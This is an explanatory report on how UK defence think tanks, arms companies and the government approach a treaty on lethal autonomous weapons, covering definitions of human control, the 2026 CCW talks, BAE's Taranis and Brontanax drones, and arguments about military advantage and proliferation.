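# UK defence think tanks and industry on regulating lethal autonomous weapons

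## What a treaty would regulate, and who speaks for British defence

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, and campaigners call it a killer robot. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties agreed to start drafting an international instrument, but not on whether it should be a treaty that legally binds the states that join it.

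British defence institutes, arms companies and former officials have argued for years over whether Britain should accept a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Much of the argument is about what the treaty would cover, which depends on how it defines those weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Whether a weapon falls within the definition depends on how its target is chosen. A remotely piloted drone such as the Royal Air Force's Protector can hold its course and height by itself, but it falls outside the definition because a crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile.

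Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it, because no force is used until a person approves. But that approval may be only a formality if an officer accepts the machine's suggestions every few seconds, without time to check them.

Mines are harder to classify. A landmine seems autonomous because it kills without anyone deciding at that moment to attack, but its pressure plate responds to weight, whether a soldier's or a farmer's, so it hardly "selects" anything. A naval mine triggered by the sound of one type of ship's engine comes closer to selecting a target. Mines also have their own rules, in a CCW protocol and the Mine Ban Convention, which Britain still urges other states to join.

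Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that the Royal Navy fits to warships as a last defence against missiles, meets the definition. In automatic mode, the radar finds an incoming object, a computer works out from its speed and heading whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires. The crew switch the mode on and can switch it off, but they do not approve each burst, since a missile may be seconds away. Phalanx also fits the draft wording in the *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), the CCW's group of governmental experts. That wording describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

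So the definition covers a gun that navies have used for decades and that hardly anyone wants to ban. A workable treaty also needs a way to distinguish acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and most proposals base that distinction on human control.

### Two phrases for human control

Human control is the judgement that people keep over an attack. They can exercise it by approving each strike, or by limiting the targets, area and time beforehand. The Phalanx naval gun relies on the second method, engaging fast incoming objects close to its ship for as long as the crew leave it in automatic mode.

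The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the early 2010s. The group meant it as a minimum standard, under which a weapon is unacceptable unless someone understands the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to answer for each attack.

The UK's own phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", dates from its 2022 defence AI policy. In *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the British campaign group UNA-UK welcomed the government's recognition that weapons without such involvement would be unacceptable, but complained of a lack of detail. The UK Government gave some of that detail in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), where it promised meaningful human control, "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", across a weapon's whole life. It said this involvement includes policy,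 testing and operator training before use, targeting procedures and system settings during use, and investigations afterwards. The right mixture varies, and a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

The two phrases differ over whether there is a minimum level of human control. The campaigners' version allows any attack to be judged by whether a person had enough control over it. Under the British version, the government decides what the context requires, and much of the human contribution may come months before an attack, at a test range or in an office. Ministers reasonably argue that no single procedure suits both Phalanx and a street battle. But a rule could still set a minimum by requiring limits on area and duration that vary by weapon. Without such a rule, it is hard to see what standard outsiders could hold Britain to.

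### The Lords committee asks for a definition

In December 2023 *Proceed with Caution*, a report by the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, urged the government to adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons without further delay. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. The committee thought the lack of a definition made it harder for Britain to form policy and take a full part in international talks. It also wanted countries to agree quickly on an effective international instrument that would prohibit weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict.

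The UK Government declined in February 2024 to adopt any official or operative definition, and gave two rather different reasons.

One concern is how a treaty would define autonomous weapons. The committee's wording describes what a system could do, regardless of the controls its users place on it. A weapon that its operators had locked into manual mode might still count as autonomous because of its "underlying system potential", and a ban would then cover it. Phalanx shows that this concern is realistic. But it applies only if a treaty bans every weapon that meets the definition, and a treaty could instead set conditions on how states use such weapons.

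The other reason is tactical. Ministers saw a strong tendency in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new prohibition. They called this a threat to UK defence interests "at the worst possible time", given the war in Ukraine, and predicted that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain others while ignoring the rules themselves. This does not answer the committee's complaint, because a government can have sound reasons not to publish a definition and still find policy harder to make without one.

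The government's reply was more favourable on other points. Ministers entirely agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They accepted that the weapons review, a state's own legal check before it fields a new weapon, must adapt to systems that keep learning, and said that a material change to a weapon would require a new review. The committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new review, but the government set none. It responded to the call for a new legal instrument by saying that humanitarian law already provides an effective framework.

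### Four ways to regulate

One option is to rely on existing law alone. Humanitarian law already obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. If they cannot meet those duties with an autonomous weapon in a given setting, using it there is already illegal. Russia's delegate supported this option in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, where the parties periodically reconsider the whole convention. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The main weakness of relying on existing law is that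 it does not settle how much human judgement an attack requires, so each state decides for itself.

A political declaration would have states publicly promise to meet certain standards without taking on legal duties, so a state that broke its promise would damage only its reputation. Governments can agree a declaration quickly, and powers that would never sign a treaty may endorse one. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, with British support. Britain has also suggested something similar in Geneva, an authoritative statement of how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with agreed best practice.

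A two-tier treaty bans some autonomous weapons and permits the rest under restrictions. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC 2026). It would restrict the others to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as missiles and tanks, which excludes objects that become military only through their use, such as a house occupied by soldiers. These rules would allow Phalanx to be used against missiles but ban a drone that hunted individual soldiers.

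Proposals described as "two-tier" differ, however, on which weapons to prohibit. In May 2023 Britain joined 51 other states in a statement that also recognised a class of prohibited weapons, but only those that humanitarian law already forbids. A government can support "prohibitions and regulations" in this sense without giving up any weapon it was entitled to have. The Red Cross proposal would outlaw weapons that a state might lawfully use today.

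The last option is a full ban on everything that meets the definition, including Phalanx unless the drafters exempted it. Press reports often describe any binding treaty as a ban, which makes this option sound more prominent than it is. The text that states have worked on in Geneva deals largely with control, risk and accountability.

### What the CCW agreed in 2026

That text began with a 2023 mandate for the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same document. The group also had to adopt its report by consensus, so any party could block it (UNODA, 2025).

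The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed its contents for the United Nations meeting the following week: a characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

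Support for going further was broad by then. Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published a count of states' positions in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It found that 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, and that 70 of these were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. It also found that 130 states favoured a binding instrument in general. Of the 26 countries most active in the March 2026 session, including Britain, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position. Under a consensus rule, any one of those eight could block an instrument that the 130 support.

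The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 after overnight negotiations. Its chair, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 participating states would start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The experts will next meet in March and August 2027. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. The agreement still goes further than the old mandate, which was limited to formulating elements of an instrument.

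### How far Britain has moved

Britain once resisted even a negotiating mandate. UNA-UK recorded its delegation saying at an earlier round of talks that it was not prepared to move to one. In about November 2021, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" and that humanitarian law was robust enough, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange.

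Britain's position has since shifted in small steps under both main parties. In 2023 the Conservative government joined the consensus behind the "elements" mandate. Labour kept to that course after taking office. UK Defence Journal's *UK committed to global discussion on autonomous weapons* reports that Lord Coaker, a defence minister, promised in October 2024 to work constructively to fulfil the mandate.

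In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain did not sign the declaration, though France, Germany and twelve other NATO members did, as the campaign group Article 36 noted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Two months later, the United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025) used similar wording and praised the text as the "best opportunity", but called it a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" rather than "negotiations".

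The gap had narrowed again by September 2026, when the British delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the UK warmly welcomed the experts' report and looked forward to a new mandate that built on it. The report contains a characterisation of autonomous weapons, so Britain has endorsed, for the CCW's purposes, the kind of description it refused to adopt at home in 2024. The delegate did not mention what legal form an agreement should take, whereas Austria, speaking next, asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

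In November the UK did not block the drafting decision, though any party could have. It is fair to say that the UK supports negotiations on an instrument, but its September statement does not commit it to a binding one.

Votes in the UN General Assembly are a weaker guide. The Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The campaign Stop Killer Robots headlined its account of the October 2026 resolution *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Neither total shows how Britain voted, and a state can back such a resolution without accepting a treaty.

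Britain has been much more consistent about the forum. In a November 2025 written answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty argued that the CCW's conclusions would have the most meaningful impact because it is inclusive, expert and consensus-based. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* had earlier pointed out that Russia had used the consensus rule as an effective veto. Both are right about consensus, which keeps the major military powers in the talks but also allows any of them to stop the work.

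### The institutes and the companies

Outside government, a handful of organisations have the most influence on this debate, and they do not all speak in the same capacity.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), founded in 1831, is a defence and security think tank near the Ministry of Defence. It is a charity funded by research grants and contracts, membership fees and donations. Its funders include governments and arms companies, including BAE Systems. RUSI publishes its authors' views without adopting them, so a RUSI paper opposing a treaty is evidence only of its author's view.

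Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, covers foreign policy more widely. It is funded by members, companies, foundations and governments. It too takes no institutional position, and its authors sometimes disagree.

RAND Europe is the non-profit European arm of the American RAND Corporation. It earns most of its income from research commissioned by clients, including the Ministry of Defence. The client usually sets the question, but the researchers reach their own findings.

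This funding is a reason to read each argument directly, noting who wrote it and when, and to be wary of claims about what RUSI as an institution believes. It does not refute any of the arguments.

Retired officers and officials speak for themselves, sometimes while holding an institute fellowship or a company post. Of the groups here, only the companies take corporate positions. BAE Systems, the missile maker MBDA and the defence technology firm QinetiQ answer to shareholders and sell to the Ministry of Defence, and their trade association, ADS, lobbies for the industry. When a company promises to keep a human in control, it is stating its policy and also pitching to its main customer at home.

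## What British arms companies build and what they say about human control

BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, has built two combat drones that are relevant to the treaty debate. Taranis, which first flew in 2013, was a one-off experiment, and BAE's engineers later described the role a person played in its attacks. BAE has said much less about how people will control Brontanax, which it showed at the Farnborough air show in July 2026 and which may lead to aircraft that the Royal Air Force uses in combat.

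### Taranis

The Ministry of Defence and BAE announced Taranis in 2006, unveiled it in 2010 and first flew it in August 2013, building only one. BAE led the project, Rolls-Royce supplied the engine, GE Aviation worked on the flight systems, and QinetiQ contributed to communications and autonomy. By July 2016 British industry and government had spent just over £200 million and were likely to spend another £40 million, according to *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016), a report by the aviation news outlet AIN on a talk by three BAE staff.

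The team flew Taranis at Woomera, a test range in the Australian desert. In the first phase, the aircraft carried an ordinary data probe and protruding aerials. For the second, they switched fully to flush-mounted versions, which are harder for radar to detect. They completed a third phase in August 2015, but the ministry had not authorised the speakers to discuss it.

Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, said the team chose a "sterile area" so that it only had to prove Taranis would stay inside it. The site, Woomera, also had little radio interference. The flights are good evidence that Taranis could follow a planned route safely, but much weaker evidence that it could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one in a populated area or stay in contact with its commander under jamming.

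Taranis never went into production. In 2016 Britain and France were paying £120 million for a joint study of a future combat drone, and they had promised to fund demonstrators by 2025. The partnership lapsed, France turned to Germany for its next combat aircraft, and Britain launched its own fighter programme, Tempest, in 2018. Since then the government has put more than £5 billion into future combat air, according to the UK Government's *£708 million to accelerate UK next generation air combat technology* (2026).

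### A strike, step by step

Taranis had three flight modes: automatic, autonomous and manual. From the BAE team's description, a strike would go roughly as follows.

1. **Take-off and transit.** In automatic mode the aircraft follows a list of waypoints, much as an airliner does on autopilot. Each waypoint carries instructions on matters such as speed, altitude and when to raise the landing gear. The second test flight had 47 of them.
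2. **Search.** At a chosen waypoint the aircraft enters autonomous mode, in which, as Wiggall put it, it "thinks for itself". It finds its own way around a box of airspace that planners have drawn, looking for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters.
3. **Identification.** Software compares what the sensor picks up with criteria that people set before the flight. When it finds a match, the aircraft sends an image to the ground station.
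4. **Approval.** The mission commander studies the image and decides whether to attack. Without approval the aircraft does not go further.
5. **Weapon release.** The aircraft plans its own attack run and afterwards assesses the damage. It needs authorisation to attack again.
6. **Return.** The aircraft leaves autonomous mode at another set waypoint and flies its planned route home. Manual mode is a backup in case something goes wrong. The test pilots never needed it, and switched it on for only 90 seconds to check that it worked.

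BAE's team reported flying Taranis on the planned routes. It also described testing the search by inserting "pop-up" threats, such as a missile battery, to see whether the aircraft would steer around them, but AIN does not report the results. None of the three speakers described a weapon release, so the attack is best treated as a design that BAE has not publicly demonstrated.

In this form Taranis was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each target. It would become one if the software attacked a matched target without that approval. The aircraft could already search, match and plan, so the change would mostly be to its software and its crew's orders, and someone watching it take off would not see it.

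A commander could also approve a whole mission in advance by ordering the aircraft to attack anything that met certain criteria inside one box of airspace for the next hour. The aircraft would then choose the individual targets, so it would meet the definition. A two-tier treaty might permit or ban it depending on how tight the commander's limits were.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK thinks this kind of conversion is likely. Its *Off the Leash* argues that drones are ideally suited to grow into autonomous weapons because developers can "bolt on" new features one at a time. Taranis supports the view that the last step, removing the commander's check, is short. That step would still be deliberate, and it would be risky because the commander who looks at the image also catches the software's mistakes.

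BAE's display at Farnborough in 2016 illustrated why an air force might be tempted to let a drone strike without asking a human. In one scenario, a drone went radio silent, found missile sites and then had to contact its ground station again for permission to strike. That call might give the drone away or fail to get through.

### "The rules of engagement could change"

British rules in 2016 required a person to authorise each target, but BAE executives told journalists at a press briefing that year that "the rules of engagement could change", according to Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting*. The Times reported that the company was working on the assumption that the armed forces might one day require an autonomous strike capability. Drone Wars UK opposes the technology and its account is second-hand, though it quotes the press coverage directly. The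 government responded by repeating that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

That January, Sir Roger Carr, then BAE's chairman, had sounded very different at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he warned against taking ethics and human judgement out of war.

The two can be reconciled, since Carr was talking about what would be right and the executives about what their customer might order. Neither statement is a position on a treaty. But the briefing suggests that BAE kept a person in the approval step because British rules required one, and ministers can change those rules. A company's promise of human control is more reliable if something outside the company enforces it.

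### Brontanax and the government's £5 billion

Brontanax is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. BAE Systems' *Brontanax* describes it as about the size of the Hawk trainer and built for electronic warfare and striking air and ground targets. A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander can operate it remotely. BAE has so far funded the work from its own research budget and is preparing the aircraft for ground tests at Warton in Lancashire, according to Naval News' *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax*. The RAF will fly it in 2027, and the results will inform its planned StormFighter drone, as Jennings reported in *Farnborough 2026* (2026).

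The government's investment plan, published at the end of June, aimed to have a demonstrator flying "by at least 2030". Three weeks later, on his second day as defence secretary, Wes Streeting used his *keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit* to bring that date forward to 2027 and said he wanted StormFighter in service by the end of the decade. He described drones that would cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon and fly in groups of five, 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them.

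BAE calls Brontanax "autonomous", but in this industry the word often means only that an aircraft can fly itself. BAE Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft* promises "meaningful human command and control retained throughout". That is welcome and close to the campaigners' phrase, but BAE does not explain on either page whether a person will approve each target, as the Taranis commander did, or only set the mission's limits. In the arrangement Streeting describes, a pilot flying a fighter and supervising five drones 500 miles away will have little time to study images, so even approval of each target could become a formality.

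StormFighter is a small part of a much larger programme. In the UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), ministers committed over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, which is less than 2 per cent of the £298 billion they plan to spend on defence. The plan's main lines for uncrewed and AI-assisted forces include these:

| Programme | Four-year funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
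| Hybrid Navy | £1.5 billion | Uncrewed missile, radar and submarine-hunting vessels alongside crewed warships |
| Land Lethality Pipeline | £400 million | Cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons for ground forces |
| Project ASGARD | £370 million | A network linking sensors, AI and weapons so that the Army can strike faster |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | £300 million | Uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters |
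| Project NYX | £220 million | Armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150 million | Vehicles to carry equipment or support close combat |

The headline total also covers surveillance drones and mine-hunting craft, and many of the armed systems may keep a person in charge of every shot, so it does not measure spending on autonomous weapons. Not all such money is new. In an earlier pledge, the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, ministers said that more than £2 billion of the money for autonomous systems was additional.

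It is less clear how the armed forces will use these machines. In *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, the UK Government promises up to 24 "autonomous armed drones" under Project NYX by 2030, for reconnaissance, precision strikes and electronic warfare, but does not explain who will approve the strikes. The investment plan promises "clear policy frameworks" on the responsible use of AI at a later date. So Britain is buying the equipment before publishing the rules that will decide how much of it a treaty's definition would cover.

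### What the companies told the Lords

The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee sought industry's views in 2023, and BAE sent a written submission. The committee also heard from Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser who sat on BAE's board. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that he declared that interest at the outset and said he was appearing as a former official.

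Sedwill preferred to adapt existing arms control. He predicted "a role for arms control agreements", with checks on software replacing inspectors who count missiles. Later in the session, a peer asked whether a regulator for civilian AI could also take on defence. Sedwill found it "very difficult to see" how an international regulatory body could be effective with autonomous weapons, but warned that he had not given the matter much thought.

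He wanted different levels of human control for different tasks. He said defence against a swarm of hypersonic drones might have to be entirely autonomous, because people could not react in time. He wanted much closer human control over attacks, and political control as well over nuclear weapons. His one recommendation to the government was to invest. He neither supported nor opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He was not speaking for BAE, so his evidence does not establish the company's position. BAE's web pages on Brontanax and its other combat drones do not mention a treaty.

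Palantir, an American software company with its largest office in London, sells systems that help armed forces combine data and find targets. Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) urged Britain to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and recommended the Pentagon's as a starting point.

Palantir was also surprisingly sceptical of the technology for an arms supplier. It compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which had repeatedly missed Elon Musk's deadlines even though roads are far simpler than battlefields. It doubted that anyone would build an acceptable general-purpose autonomous weapon. It thought a narrow one might be possible, such as one that attacked only tanks in certain weather and terrain, but even that might prove unfit to field after years of development. Palantir thought the final decision to strike should stay with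 a person.

Palantir thought that humanitarian law "may provide a sufficient legal basis", but that governments should strengthen and perhaps extend it. It mainly proposed using weapons reviews to deal with brittleness, the tendency of AI models to fail when conditions differ from those they were trained on. Developers would have to state the conditions in which a system works and maintain the system for the long term. Palantir took no position on a binding treaty.

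### Does commercial interest shape the advice?

In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence listed the government's dependence on private contractors among his concerns about human control. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun examined a related danger, regulatory capture, in *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They use the term to mean that industry's involvement in policy has slid into undue influence over rules and standards.

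Neither Sedwill nor Palantir argued against a treaty in their evidence to the Lords, so that evidence does not support the charge that companies oppose one to protect their sales. Some of Palantir's advice may still be self-interested, though that would not make it wrong. Its software helps people make targeting decisions, so a rule that keeps those decisions with people would protect its market. It also proposed long-term maintenance duties, which a large company could bear more easily than a start-up. However, Palantir asked for close attention to AI that only advises commanders, which would mean more scrutiny of its own products.

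BAE's stake is plainer, because it has spent its own money on Brontanax and needs customers. But it hardly has to lobby for the idea, because the government already shares its interest. Streeting said at Farnborough that the world market for such aircraft could exceed £125 billion by 2050, and that he expected Britain to excel in it. In the same speech, he announced a £708 million contract extension for BAE. The government that will negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva also buys from BAE and helps to sell its aircraft abroad.

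Drone Wars UK argued in 2016 that states find it almost impossible not to deploy a technology once companies have developed it. Taranis is a partial counterexample, because Britain paid for it and flew it but never put it into service. However, BAE says Brontanax draws on more than 25 years of its work on uncrewed and autonomous systems, so the company is still using what it learned from Taranis.

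Industry's defenders reply that governments cannot write good rules for machines they do not understand. SIPRI notes that many states want companies involved for this reason, since companies often build and maintain the systems. Palantir's submission contains a good example of what they can offer. It explained that developers normally train a model and then fix its settings until they release an updated version, whereas many people assume that a machine-learning weapon goes on learning in the field. A rule that required a fresh weapons review only for systems that learn during use would therefore miss most machine-learning weapons, while a rule tied to software updates would cover them.

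Governments have insisted that the final decisions belong to states alone. Blanchard and Bruun answer that formal control "does not guarantee independent decision making". States also need enough in-house knowledge to set the terms on which companies take part and to judge what companies tell them. Britain had trouble meeting that standard in 2023. Palantir, itself a supplier, told the Lords that the armed forces struggled to recruit AI specialists, partly because of "sharply uncompetitive" pay, and that they needed such people to hold suppliers to account. The 2026 investment plan promises more specialist staff and a new AI advisory group. They will have to judge whether a company is right if it tells ministers that a proposed treaty rule is technically unworkable.

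## Would a treaty give away military advantage?

In April 2023 Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member of the Lords committee, worried that bad publicity might lead Britain to reject autonomous weapons altogether. "We would then be extraordinarily disadvantaged", he told witnesses, in a war against an enemy that had them. Opponents of a binding treaty make much the same argument:

1. Autonomy gives armed forces important advantages.
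2. Britain's rivals will pursue autonomous weapons whatever Britain signs.
3. A treaty would deny Britain weapons that it needs.
4. So Britain should not join one.

A lot depends on whether they have in mind a full ban or a two-tier treaty.

### What autonomy offers

The clearest benefit of autonomy is speed. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a data scientist who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that with threats such as hypersonic missiles there was "no way of having a human in the loop". A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a ship's radar first picked it up 35 kilometres away, the crew would have about 20 seconds to identify it and shoot it down. James Black of RAND Europe had told the committee in April that without an autonomous response, the ship would be hit unless the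 navy kept it out of the area.

Autonomous weapons can also keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. Sidharth Kaushal, a research fellow at RUSI, made this point to Parliament's all-party group on AI in September 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence*, APPG AI, 2022). Russia and other adversaries had worked hard on electronic warfare and long-range air defences, so he thought controlling weapons from a distance might be "exceedingly difficult". He saw this as a strong military incentive for autonomy, though he also thought the ethical questions were highly relevant.

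Machines can also stay on station longer than people. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, gave the Lords the example of a shoal of underwater craft that could remain at sea indefinitely.

Autonomy may matter most because it lets one person manage many weapons. Kaushal expected cheaper processors, 3D-printed airframes and more powerful explosives to bring back masses of inexpensive weapons. The Houthis in Yemen had already sent expendable drones against far more expensive Saudi air defences, so even an occasional hit made the attacks worthwhile. Lord Sedwill thought Britain had particular reason to invest, since it could not match the largest powers in numbers.

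The case for precision is more disputed. Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then working at Fujitsu, suggested testing people and machines on the same targeting tasks. He thought that if the machines both attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer right ones, it would be unethical not to delegate to them. But the results would be only as reliable as the test, and an enemy will try to create conditions the testers never thought of. Kaushal warned that opponents might feed an AI misleading data in peacetime to mistrain it.

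Autonomy also adds little when something other than human decision-making slows an attack down. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a RUSI paper by O'Neill, Cranny-Evans and Ashbridge (2024), gives the example of Russian artillery in Ukraine, which has hit targets within five minutes of a drone spotting them. It takes time to load and aim the gun, and for the shell to reach its target. Automating the whole process would protect the gun crew but would probably not make the attack much faster or more accurate.

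### Forty drones in sixty seconds

Human approval does become the bottleneck in some cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 attack drones reach a military base within 60 seconds. The base has ten operators, and each needs 20 seconds to check a target and approve a shot. Each operator can approve three shots in that minute, or 30 in total, so ten drones get through even if every shot hits.

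The base could add operators or have them check faster. Fourteen operators could cover all 40 drones, and so could ten if they spent 15 seconds on each check. But an attack by 400 drones would require 134 operators at the original speed, and hurried checks are more likely to be a formality.

Now suppose the commander approves the defence in advance. For the next ten minutes, the guns may fire at any small aircraft that flies towards the base and comes within three kilometres, and the commander has cleared friendly and civilian aircraft from that airspace. The limit is now how fast the guns can fire. Eight guns that each need ten seconds per drone can engage 48 drones in the minute, which is more than enough.

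The advantage remains if the guns sometimes miss. If nine shots in ten hit, 13 drones get through when operators approve each shot, but only four do when the commander has approved the defence in advance, even if the guns get no second attempt at the drones they miss.

Under the advance approval, the guns are autonomous weapons, so a full ban would forbid this defence. The Red Cross's proposal would probably allow it, because attack drones are military objectives by nature, the guns do not target people, and the commander has limited the area and the time. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which wants a treaty, told the all-party group that there was wide recognition that meaningful human control required such limits. She added that people must understand the weapon's target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that makes it fire, including what else might match it. In this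 case, a drone carrying medical supplies could match it.

The same reasoning applies to the hypersonic missile, which is even harder to mistake for anything civilian. So the two cases that best show the need for speed are good arguments against a full ban but weak ones against a two-tier treaty.

### How far the weapons will spread

The RUSI paper, published in February 2024, opens by calling the spread of autonomous weapons "inevitable". O'Neill and his co-authors based it on published sources and interviews with three experts. Cranny-Evans has since gone to work for Helsing, a defence AI company. They divide the weapons into three categories, according to who can make or buy them:

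| Category | Example | Likelihood of spread | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade ("minimum viable product") | A hobby drone with free image-recognition software | Very high | Low in small numbers, greater at scale |
| Off-the-shelf | Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radars | High | Higher, especially at scale |
| Boutique | Advanced uncrewed combat jets | Relatively low | Very high |

Homemade autonomous weapons take little expertise to build. Hobbyists have used image recognition to make cat flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey, and a fighter could train similar software to recognise tanks. When Islamic State held Mosul, the software would have needed to recognise only two models, because the only tanks in the city were the Iraqi army's Abrams and T-72s. But such weapons are fragile, and a few would not change the outcome of a battle.

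Off-the-shelf weapons are sturdier, and anyone with enough money may be able to buy them. At least six countries have the Harpy, including China and India. The RUSI authors considered Iran arguably the most worrying supplier because it has armed groups such as the Houthis. Boutique weapons cost billions to develop and could upset the nuclear balance, for instance by hunting nuclear-armed submarines. Their owners have good reason to keep the technology to themselves.

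O'Neill and colleagues argued that armies will want an available weapon only if it also offers an "adoption advantage", meaning that it does the job at least as well as people or existing weapons, costs less, and is easy enough to develop and field. They judged that advanced conventional weapons often still had the advantage over homemade and off-the-shelf autonomous ones. Radar-hunting weapons were an exception, because few civilian devices emit similar signals and the alternative is to risk aircraft and pilots. O'Neill and colleagues also suggested that armies might get better results by automating only parts of an attack, since weapons that select their own targets are less predictable.

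The spread of homemade weapons is a poor reason to reject a treaty. No treaty will bind a terrorist group, but Britain needs defences to stop homemade autonomous drones and does not need to have such drones itself. Western armed forces lacked these defences in sufficient depth, according to RUSI's *Recording* of the paper's launch event.

For the other two categories, wider spread may be a reason to want rules. States largely control who makes and sells these weapons, so duties on states could affect how many there are and who gets them. O'Neill and his colleagues thought an outright ban impractical, but regulation of particular uses plausible and perhaps desirable. They also recommended export controls and stronger criminal law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), an article for the London journal Survival, Altmann and Sauer note the weapons' tendency to spread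 and warn that they would make crises less stable and more likely to escalate.

Payne is more pessimistic about regulation. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that an arms race was already under way. States face a security dilemma, in which each arms itself because it fears what the others are building, and he expected this to push them to take more risks with AI. He was uncomfortable with this conclusion, and said he was "arguing against what I want to argue". The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *The arms race towards autonomous weapons*, called the witnesses at that session pro-industry and fatalistic. That seems unfair to Payne, whose point about incentives is sound. But his argument shows only that some states will refuse limits or break them, which is also true of treaties Britain has joined.

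### China and the war in Ukraine

More recent evidence supports the claim that rivals will press ahead. In August 2026 RUSI published *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus Defence and Space. He argued that a war fought mainly by machines would be won by whoever could combine AI with robotics and build the result by the million, which today means China. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. China also makes at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors.

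These figures are a good reason to worry about Britain's supply chains, but staying out of a treaty would not give Britain more factories or magnets. The figures may even be a reason to support a treaty. If China can build far more autonomous weapons than Europe, a limit that both sides observed would constrain China more. But China might not observe it. O'Neill and his colleagues noted that China's public support for prohibition and regulation contradicted what its army and ruling party said in private.

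In Ukraine, both sides have reportedly let AI choose targets. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a test from two years earlier, described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry who heads the drone maker Aero Center. By his account, quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there.

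Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account of fully autonomous drones killing Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test as unconfirmed. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the test was a one-off, and it is unclear whether the drones did better than human pilots would have. The same article cites a Ukrainian commander who said his pilots used only semi-autonomous drones, with people making the key decisions. Ukraine may have avoided wider use of fully autonomous drones because they were not very useful, or because of the danger to civilians and its own troops.

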